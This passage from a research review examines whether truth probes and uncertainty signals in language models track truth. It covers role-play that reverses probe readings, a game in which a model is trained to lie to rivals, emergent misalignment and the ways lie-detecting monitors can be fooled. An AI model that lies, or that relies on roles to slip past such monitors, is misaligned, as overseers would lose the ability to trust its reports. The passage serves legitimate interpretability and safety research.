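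They define the premise effect as the probability with the premise called correct minus the probability with no premise. One error score, SV, adds up the premise effects that go in the wrong direction. Four others measure inconsistency as a multiple of the premise effect:

- E1 is the size of the shift caused by random letters.
- E2 is the size of the shift caused by an unrelated premise.
- E3 assumes that the model should accept what the prompt asserts. It counts cases where a supporting premise called incorrect still makes the statement more probable, or a contradicting one less probable.
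- E4 assumes that the model should rely on its own view of the premise. It counts any difference between calling the premise correct and calling it incorrect.

The picture results illustrate E3 and E4. Calling a supporting premise incorrect still raises the average probability from 0.51 to 0.81, which is 0.30/0.39, or 77%, of the full premise effect. The difference between "correct" and "incorrect" accounts for the remaining 0.09/0.39, or 23%. Averaging over individual statements, as the paper does, gives similar values of 0.79 for E3 and 0.28 for E4.

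A low E4 could mean that the model was relying on its own estimate of whether the premise was true. That doesn't explain the result for the pictures, because the model had no information about whether four children were playing in water. The probe was more likely responding to the mention of water, and whether the prompt called the description correct had little effect.

Irrelevant text also changed the probes' scores. For the most accurate science probe trained without premises, random letters had about as large an effect as a real premise (E1 = 1.04), and unrelated premises had a slightly smaller one (E2 = 0.90). Training with premises lowered these values to 0.52 and 0.58. E1 and E2 ignore the direction of each shift, so the shifts may partly cancel out on average, but they would still cause errors in a monitor that flags individual statements.

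To test for a causal effect, Schouten and colleagues changed the activations of Llama-2-13B at the end of each premise. In layers 8 to 14, they moved a premise that the prompt called correct towards "false" along the probe's direction. Statements that followed from the premise then became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and statements that contradicted it became more probable. This suggests that the model uses the direction to work out what a premise implies. They measured the effect with the same probe direction, though, so the result doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

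### How context changes the angle and length of truth vectors

Adding context may also change the direction along which true and false answers separate. *How Context Shapes Truth* measures this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the researchers told the model to support it or refute it, with and without a context passage. They recorded the activations just before the first word of the answer and subtracted the ones for the false answer from those for the true answer. This gives two truth vectors per statement, v_c with context and v_n without. The angle between them is

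θ = arccos(v_c · v_n / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖))

and the relative magnitude is ‖v_c‖²/‖v_n‖². If v_n is (1, 0) and v_c is (0.5, 1), for instance, the angle is about 63° and the relative magnitude is 1.25. Because the lengths are squared, a relative magnitude of 1.25 means that the vector is about 12% longer.

In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest between layers 20 and 25. The angle then levelled off or rose, depending on the dataset. Passages that contradicted stored knowledge gave larger angles than passages that agreed with it, and in every model except SmolLM3 those angles grew again in the later layers. The vectors were usually longest, relative to those without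 context, in the middle layers.

The researchers also compared relevant passages with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to passages that belonged to other statements. The table shows the comparison with random Wikipedia paragraphs. A positive number means the relevant passage gave a larger value at the last layer.

| Model | Angle, contradicting passage | Angle, agreeing passage | Magnitude, contradicting passage | Magnitude, agreeing passage |
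|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.1° | −7.0° | +0.20 | +0.39 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +16.2° | +4.9° | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5° | −7.9° | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +4.9° | +1.7° | +0.25 | +0.13 |

The paper concludes that larger models distinguish relevant from irrelevant context mainly by the angle the vector turns, and smaller ones by the change in its magnitude. But the four models tested each came from a different family, so differences in training could explain the result equally well. Relevance made less difference on technical legal texts, where random text often turned the vector more than the relevant passage did.

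A bigger problem is that neither measure depends on which answer is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its vectors but leave the angle and magnitude unchanged. The measurements therefore show how context changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it. That difference may well involve truth, but it also includes the instruction about which side to take. Neither measure was consistently related to changes in the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False", either.

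### Which side is right

The paper suggests that developers could use an unusually large angle as a sign that a retrieved document conflicts with what the model has stored. They would still have to work out whether to trust the document or the model. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example where the document is right. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match would register a conflict with an accurate report of it, just as it would with the claim about Sydney.

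A mismatch signal can also miss errors. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a prompt that repeats the mistake creates no conflict. An invented detail may not create one either, because the model may have nothing stored that contradicts it. Laraspata and colleagues tested conflict probes on hallucinated answers and hallucination probes on conflicts, and concluded that knowledge conflict can't fully explain the activation patterns of hallucinations.

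A model needs something like a signal for what follows from the prompt to reason about a hypothetical, follow the plot of a novel or summarise an article that may be wrong. That signal can be mistaken for a signal of truth. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on plain facts with Llama-3.1-8B also distinguished right from wrong answers about a passage in the prompt. But the researchers changed only the answers, not the passages, so nearly all the right answers may also have been true of the world. A more encouraging result is that the probes did almost as well on exam questions when three of the five worked examples in the prompt had wrong answers. But those examples concerned other questions, so they didn't contradict the answer being judged.

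*Mechanist* (2026) describes prompts that could separate truth from plausibility. In a version adapted to Australia, both prompts would begin "James believes the capital of Australia is Sydney." One would continue "In reality, the capital of Australia is" and the other "James thinks the capital of Australia is". The fitting answers are Canberra and Sydney, respectively. A researcher could complete both prompts with "Sydney" and probe the last word, but a high score on the second would be ambiguous because "James thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney" is a true sentence about James. A cleaner test would add a separate sentence, "The capital of Australia is Sydney", after each prompt and check that a truth probe gives it a low score both times.

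## Testing the signal in conversation and role-play

A prompt can lead a model to say false things by giving it a role to play, even if the prompt itself states nothing false. If a probe's scores change when the model takes on the role, the probe may be tracking what the character would say rather than what is true.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model with 27 billion parameters. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so the opposite answer was correct. After they removed ambiguous cases by hand, "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Some questions were generic, mostly basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

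The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer word. They trained a logistic regression probe on 90% of the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. To summarise its scores on a set of questions, they used a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If "No" scores 4 and "Yes" scores −3, the question about sound adds 7 to the margin. A negative total means the probe tends to score the other answer above the factual one. Any general tendency to score "Yes" higher cancels out over a balanced set.

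Next, the researchers put a short conversation before the questions. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. In the scripted replies, the model agreed and then answered two questions falsely, including a claim that the Earth is larger than the Sun. On science questions left out of training, the margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. The model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way, and both reversals also occurred in Qwen3-14B.

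The announcement contains no evidence about sound or the Sun, so it should not have changed a signal that tracks truth. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the probe picks up which answer the model treats as the right one to give. In ordinary prompts this is nearly always the factual answer, because post-training rewards factual answers.

### A game with an ally and a rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a small game to show why this ambiguity arises. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it. The model should give the true value if the user is an ally and the opposite value if the user is a rival.

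| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the last two columns are identical, so training a probe on those prompts to predict the secret bit is the same as training it to predict the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. For rivals, the two columns are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the secret bit and the required answer must add up to 1. An AUROC near 0 for the bit may only mean that the probe is tracking the required answer, so it doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the fact.

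To test this, Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. Each prompt assigned a random letter to each value of the secret bit, and the model answered with a letter, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a particular output symbol. The probes read the final layer at the end of the prompt. On prompts from rivals, a probe trained only on prompts from allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on prompts from both had an AUROC of 1.000. The contrast was similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and in models that had only been instructed to lie to rivals.

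A linear probe can't recover the bit by adding a score for the required answer to a score for the user's identity, just as it couldn't combine a familiar pairing with "not". The second probe must therefore have used other information about the bit. However, it also had about twice as many training examples as the first, and Jayabahu can't say how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

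Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may also have been detecting a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to compare two numbers to work out the bit. A probe trained on both kinds of user scored at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which suggests the model computed the result. But in another Gemma model, probes trained on stated bits scored as low as 0.282 on computed ones. So a direction that perfectly recovers a fact in one task can be misleading in another, even within the same small game.

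The game also shows that comparing prompts can mislead when a new probe is trained for each one. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction about rivals. The AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 with a new ally-only probe for each version, but from 0.875 to 1.000 with a single probe trained on another version. For one version, both probes were perfect on allies, but on the same rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986. Scores can therefore change between conditions because the probe changed, even if the model has lost no information.

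### Conversations that reverse the readings

Lampinen and colleagues handled the opposite-day prompt in much the same way. They retrained their probe on science questions with and without the prompt, training it to score factual answers higher in both cases. They then tested it on two longer conversations. One was a published conversation with a model about its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed both as though it had.

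The probe's margin stayed roughly the same on general science questions but became negative on questions about the topic of each conversation. After the first conversation, for example, the probe tended to score claims that the model is conscious as more factual than denials. The model's own answers also changed.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
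|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The researchers count a denial of consciousness as the correct answer, which some philosophers would dispute. The conversation about chakras mostly avoids this problem, and the probe's readings reversed there too.

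The probe trained on opposite-day examples evidently didn't generalize to role-play as a mystic. This may be because a model has to work out the real answer before it can give the opposite, but can speak as a mystic without doing so.

The readings also reversed when the researchers had a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, so the effect didn't depend on using conversations from elsewhere. The researchers then replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. In another test, they extended the chakras conversation so that the user asks the model to review its answers and the model criticises them. This moved the margin back towards the facts, but not above zero.

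Lampinen and colleagues think such quick reversals fit role-play better than a change in what the model knows. Their results with stories support this view. The readings hardly changed after the model appeared to have written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had a larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations. So false content alone is not enough to reverse the readings, and it seems to matter whether the model has spoken as the character. But the study used only a few conversations and stories, which also differed in wording and subject.

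The readings changed somewhat less in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter version, possibly because the smallest model uses the conversation less. Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no truth labels, was less stable than the labelled probe. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance even on general science.

### Characters from the past

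On most subjects, it is easier to say what a historical figure should believe than what a fictional mystic should, because the mistakes of the figure's era are well documented. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five typical characters, such as an Athenian chronicler. The main test models were Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For each character, the researchers generated 120 statements of each kind in this table, which gives examples for Darwin.

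| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | The luminiferous aether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift across the Earth. |

The main comparison is between false statements the character believes and false statements the character doesn't. If role-play raises the truth reading for the claim that the aether exists but not for the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, the character's beliefs are affecting the reading.

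Before any role-play, falsehoods the character would accept had nearly the same average score as those the character would reject. In one check, the averages were −1.10 and −0.97, respectively, while truths the character would accept averaged +0.41. So past belief in a falsehood didn't raise its truth score. This is encouraging, but the probe could still be tracking modern consensus, since modern texts describe the aether as a discarded idea.

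The researchers induced each character in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character, the era and the limits of the character's knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical details without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning (further training) used 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trained the model to prefer in-character answers and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

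The model identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt, 98% of the time after fine-tuning, and about half the time with the 32 biographical answers.

To compare models, the researchers rescaled the probe's score s using the average scores of ordinary true and false statements:

rescaled score = (s − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

An ordinary falsehood therefore scores about 0 and an ordinary truth about 1. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, falsehoods the character would accept scored only 0.05 higher in Llama and 0.04 higher in Qwen.

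The fine-tuned models also backed down easily. The researchers had a model assert one of the character's false beliefs, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama maintained the claim in 14% of cases. When challenged about the aether, the model playing Darwin responded, still in character, that the subject was beyond its competence. After Open Character Training, Llama maintained 62% of the false claims. The truth readings for these claims also rose relative to those for falsehoods the character would reject, by 0.12 at layer 30 and 0.20 at layer 56.

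The lighter methods had some effect. At layer 30 of Llama, the system prompt lowered the unscaled scores of all kinds of statement. Scores fell by 1.61 for truths the character would accept but by only 0.91 for falsehoods the character would accept, so the gap between these two groups shrank by 0.70. But layer 30 is a poor place to measure the effect, because the researchers had trained the probe on plain text, and on statements in chat format it did no better than chance in layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, its AUROC on such statements was 0.92.

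The researchers warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief, particularly on old beliefs, which are false but plausible. As a check, they trained another probe to separate the falsehoods a character would accept from those the character would reject. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. This is only weakly reassuring, because Ying and colleagues showed that two probes can rank statements similarly even when the ordinary cosine between their directions is near zero.

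### Training that changes the truth readings

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow subject can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice may start to endorse violence. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares role-played characters with three models trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers to between 6% and 13% of open-ended questions.

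The table shows how much the training raised the rescaled truth readings of several kinds of false statement.

| False statements | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials of historical atrocities | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| Praise for people responsible for atrocities | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Conspiracy theories | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| Claims that AI should dominate people | +0.03 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
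| Simple facts, such as capital cities | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

None of these subjects is medical, so the change had spread well beyond the training data. In Llama, the change was larger than the one from fine-tuning on a character with the same number of examples. The researchers measured each model with a probe trained on its own activations, because the truth direction had rotated. With the original model's probe, the rise for denials of atrocities was larger in all three models, at about 0.5, so the new probes didn't cause the rise.

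The researchers describe this as a broad shift in what the model treats as true, while role-play mostly changes what it says. But the readings for simple facts hardly moved in Llama or Qwen3-8B. Many of the other statements are moral judgments, such as whether shoplifting is wrong, so a higher reading for them doesn't mean the model has changed its view of a fact.

The behavioural evidence is also hard to interpret, because the truth signal alone can't explain why the misaligned models defended false claims. The misaligned Llama maintained 56% of its false claims when challenged and reasoned from 82% of them. But the misaligned models also defended false claims about simple facts at high rates, even where the truth readings had barely changed.

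In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to assert false versions of 12 recent events, one event at a time. Some of the models became misaligned, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Misalignment was greatest where a truth probe still scored the true version well above the false one. Across events, the correlation between this gap and misalignment was 0.96, excluding one outlier. When the training data instead described a coherent world in which the false version had happened, the probe's scores shifted toward the false version, and misalignment was lower for 11 of the 12 events.

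Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the fact on which they had trained the model, while the study that found higher truth readings for falsehoods in misaligned models tested subjects far from its medical training data. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could still represent the trained claim as false while its readings on other subjects shift.

The pattern also did not hold throughout their own study. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on increasingly wrong answers to mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports questions. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. As the training answers became more wrong, the truth probe got worse at separating them from correct ones, even though the model still gave the correct answers a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. The two measures of what the model believed therefore disagreed.

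Another reason for caution is that *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found little evidence of a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, the misalignment depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data, such as response length.

### Why the results differ

The studies of conversation and role-play differ in how they trained their probes, where they read the activations, and what the models were doing.

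| Study | Training data for the probe | Where the probe reads | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Science questions, with and without opposite day | The "Yes" or "No" in the model's answer | A character the model has spoken as for several turns |
| *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* | Plain true and false statements | The end of a statement in the user's message | A character from a prompt, examples or fine-tuning |
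| Jayabahu | Prompts from allies, or from allies and rivals | The end of the prompt, before the answer | A player who lies to rivals |

The position of the token affects what a probe can detect. The activations at the model's own "Yes" may encode whether the answer suits the character. At the end of a user's statement, the model hasn't yet had to accept or reject the claim in character. This could help explain why historical characters changed the truth readings so little. But the researchers report similar results when the statements were placed in the model's turn, so position probably isn't the whole explanation.

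How well truth probes transfer also depends on the format of the conversation. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that truth directions were similar across different wordings of a request to judge a statement, but probes trained without such a request didn't transfer consistently to prompts that included one.

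The difference in subject matter may explain why the signal reversed on questions about chakras but not on general science. Before any conversation, Gemma answered 99% of the general questions correctly but only 78% of those on chakras, so its signal on chakras may already have been weaker. The conversations also gave it no reason to change its answers to general questions, such as those about sound in a vacuum. A better test would use a role that directly contradicts something the model knows well. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts for such roles, including a flat-earther who must say whether the Earth is a globe. A long conversation with the model in this role would show whether the signal for a well-known fact can also reverse.

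It is harder to compare how deeply the models took on their roles. The chakras conversation reversed the probe's readings, while fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers barely moved them, even though only fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A long conversation may commit the model to particular claims, whereas the fine-tuning data covered ordinary questions, such as which smells bring back memories. Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that models infer from context whether a text comes from a truthful source, which would also predict a larger effect from a character who has already said many false things.

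Roles may affect other probes too. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a model encodes traits such as assertiveness differently depending on its character, so probes work better for some characters than for others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how a model's activations drift from those of its usual assistant character over a conversation. A developer could use a similar measure to flag conversations in which a truth probe may no longer be reliable, but not to determine which claims are true.

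Critics can fairly conclude that a probe that scores well on short, honest prompts may not separate true from false statements once the model plays a role. After the chakras conversation, for example, a monitor using Lampinen and colleagues' probe would have tended to mark the mystic's false claims as factual. Defenders can reply that the model may still represent the truth even when a probe's scores reverse. In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained on both honest and dishonest answers could still detect it.

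That remedy requires labelled examples of the model lying, which a developer may not have if they have never caught it lying. The examples must also cover the right kind of role, since training on opposite day didn't help with chakras. Researchers could train a probe on many role-play conversations, with labels based on the facts, and test it on a character left out of training. If the probe worked, the model must have kept a signal for the facts while playing that character. If the probe failed, the signal might be gone, or it might lie along a direction that the probe couldn't learn from the other characters.

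## Finding out what uncertainty signals track

Truth probes need labelled examples, which developers often lack for the cases that matter most, but many uncertainty signals don't. They measure how unsure a model is of its answer, on the assumption that it will be less sure when it is wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) defines uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions. There is no ground truth for this spread, so researchers compare it with something that has one, usually whether the model's answer was correct. A high AUROC shows that uncertainty and error tend to occur together on the test questions, but the signal may track something else that often accompanies error, such as an unfamiliar name.

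### Entropy over words and over meanings

The simplest signal is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where the sum runs over all tokens t. With natural logarithms, H is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens share it equally. But as *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes, token entropy mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about language. A model that is sure of Australia's capital may still be undecided between "Canberra" and "The", because either could begin the right answer.

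Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to remove the uncertainty about wording. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller language model puts two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

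In symbols, if p(s) is the probability of answer s and p(c) is the total for group c,

p(c) = Σ p(s) for all s in c

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

In a manual check, the grouping was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on questions about a passage. If the model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can use the share of sampled answers in each group instead.

Suppose a researcher asks three models for the capital of Australia and samples ten answers from each.

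| Model | Answers grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra 4, Sydney 3, Melbourne 2, Perth 1 | 1.28 | 4 of 10 |
| B | Sydney 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| C | Canberra 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

For model A, the sum is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28, a clear sign of uncertainty. Model B is always wrong, but its entropy is 0, the same as model C's, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that Canberra is the capital. Suppose five of model B's answers are "Sydney", three are "It's Sydney" and two are "The capital is Sydney". The entropy over exact wordings would be 1.03. Grouping by meaning correctly lowers it to 0, since all ten answers agree, but this makes model B look more certain of its wrong answer.

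Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, say their method is meant to catch only arbitrary errors, which change when the model runs again with a different random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The method does not cover mistakes that a model has learned from its training data.

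Within that scope, the method works fairly well. The researchers tested six LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. With ten sampled answers per question, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without grouping reached 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a probe on the model's final activations 0.687. They conclude that arbitrary errors are a major part of models' mistakes, since the probe could in principle catch other errors too and still did worse. That argument depends on how well the probe detects errors, and it lost accuracy when its training questions differed from the test questions. Grouping can also make a correct answer score as uncertain. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date.

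Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors like model B's by collecting wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores follow almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, and few correct answers can have lower entropy. Their count of such errors is more informative. On science questions, varying errors became much rarer as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models grew to about 70 billion parameters, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy would therefore miss a growing share of the errors that remain in larger models.

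### Predicting what the model knows

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question, before proposing one. The predictions were largely successful, but a year later Kuhn and colleagues pointed out that these predictors seemed unreliable on questions unlike those in their training data.

Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that stated confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to answer. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the model's token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would later answer or abstain, but it was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right. In the activations of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the directions for abstention and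 correctness were nearly perpendicular. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed whether it abstained.

### Features for known and unknown names

One thing that makes a model ready to answer is a familiar name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of many possible directions:

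x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Only a few of the values a₁, a₂ and so on are above zero for any one token. Researchers call each direction, together with its value, a feature. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

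separation = share of known names where it is active − share of unknown names where it is active

To find a general "known" feature, the researchers looked for one that separated the names well even on its worst entity type. They found an "unknown" feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" feature to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. Titles of songs released after the models' training activated "unknown" features more often and "known" features less often.

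To test whether these features affect the chat versions of the models, the researchers next added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, for every type of entity. It could also make the model refuse to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model confidently invent facts. The model normally declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but with the feature strengthened, it replied that he was a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

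They also found that certain attention heads in later layers, which fetch facts from the position of the name, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was known. This suggests that the feature helps control whether the model retrieves facts.

The steering results were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama-3.1-8B. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the activations, so the tests show the features' effects when greatly amplified, which may be larger than their effects in normal use.

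A model can also recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked about. A player whose team and birthplace the model knows counts as "known" even if the model doesn't know his birth date. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately for features that predict wrong answers. The best one in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This feature may be a better sign of missing knowledge than name recognition, but it is much less accurate than the near-perfect probes for simple facts.

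### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series on how models work internally. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the activation of other features on a given prompt.

The model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. The graphs suggest that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user addresses the assistant, and that an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A question about Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers "Basketball".

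To test this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The same circuit can let a falsehood through. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. The proposed explanation has four steps:

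1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
2. Karpathy's name activates some of the "known answer" features.
3. Those features suppress the "can't answer" group, even though the model doesn't confidently know any of his papers.
4. Having committed to an answer, the model picks a plausible one, a famous paper from his field.

When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. It also refused when asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, but invented a paper once they activated the same features. So refusal seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, but users need it to depend on whether the model can recall the particular fact.

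This account covers one falsehood in one model, and it has gaps. The "known answer" features were only weakly active for Karpathy. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The changes also had interesting effects only when they were much larger than the features' normal values, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

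*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between familiarity and accuracy on many more names, in four versions of the Polish model Bielik. The prompts asked in Polish who someone was, some naming famous athletes, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and others using invented names. A probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. The last two columns show how many of 42 famous athletes the model described correctly in all five sampled answers.

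| Parameters | AUROC for famous or invented | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model could distinguish famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it rarely described a famous athlete without error. It often identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship. Strict grading also marked some answers wrong because they had been cut short, but accuracy rose with model size in the same way under lenient grading. Among the famous athletes, no signal that Brzezinka tested reliably separated correct descriptions from false ones.

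Measures of how concentrated the activations were, which need no labels, separated famous athletes from obscure but real ones with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00, so the familiarity signal was not just a reaction to odd spelling. But the models made almost no use of it to hold back, refusing twice and hedging once in 2,520 answers, most of them about obscure or invented athletes. If Claude's default refusal comes from post-training, as Anthropic's researchers suggest, Bielik's post-training may not have produced one.

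The familiarity of a name can also affect entropy. In *Contrastive Projection* (2026), a model's entropy was 1.5 to 2.5 after prompts about real inventors and 3.4 to 6.3 after prompts about fictional ones. Low entropy may therefore mean only that the name is familiar to the model.

### Separating uncertainty from error

Uncertain answers are more often wrong, so a feature that is active on wrong answers may be responding to uncertainty. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations separately by certainty and knowledge, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it has the right one stored. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division to look for separate uncertainty and correctness features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

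They gave the models about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the exam set MMLU and computed the entropy over the four options. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident, and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. They then made two comparisons for each sparse-autoencoder feature:

- Correct answers only: is the feature more active when the model is uncertain than when it is confident?
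- Confident answers only: is the feature more active when the answer is wrong than when it is right?

A feature that passed only one comparison went into the uncertainty group or the error group, and a feature that passed both went into a mixed group. To see what the features do, the researchers set the feature values to zero while the model answered.

| Group | Features in Llama | Features in Gemma | Effect of removing features |
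|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | A single feature could cut accuracy by 10 points in Llama and 9 in Gemma |
| Error only | 255 | 3,778 | Almost none on average |
| Mixed | 102 | 934 | Removing a selected set raised accuracy by 1.1 points in Llama and 0.2 in Gemma |

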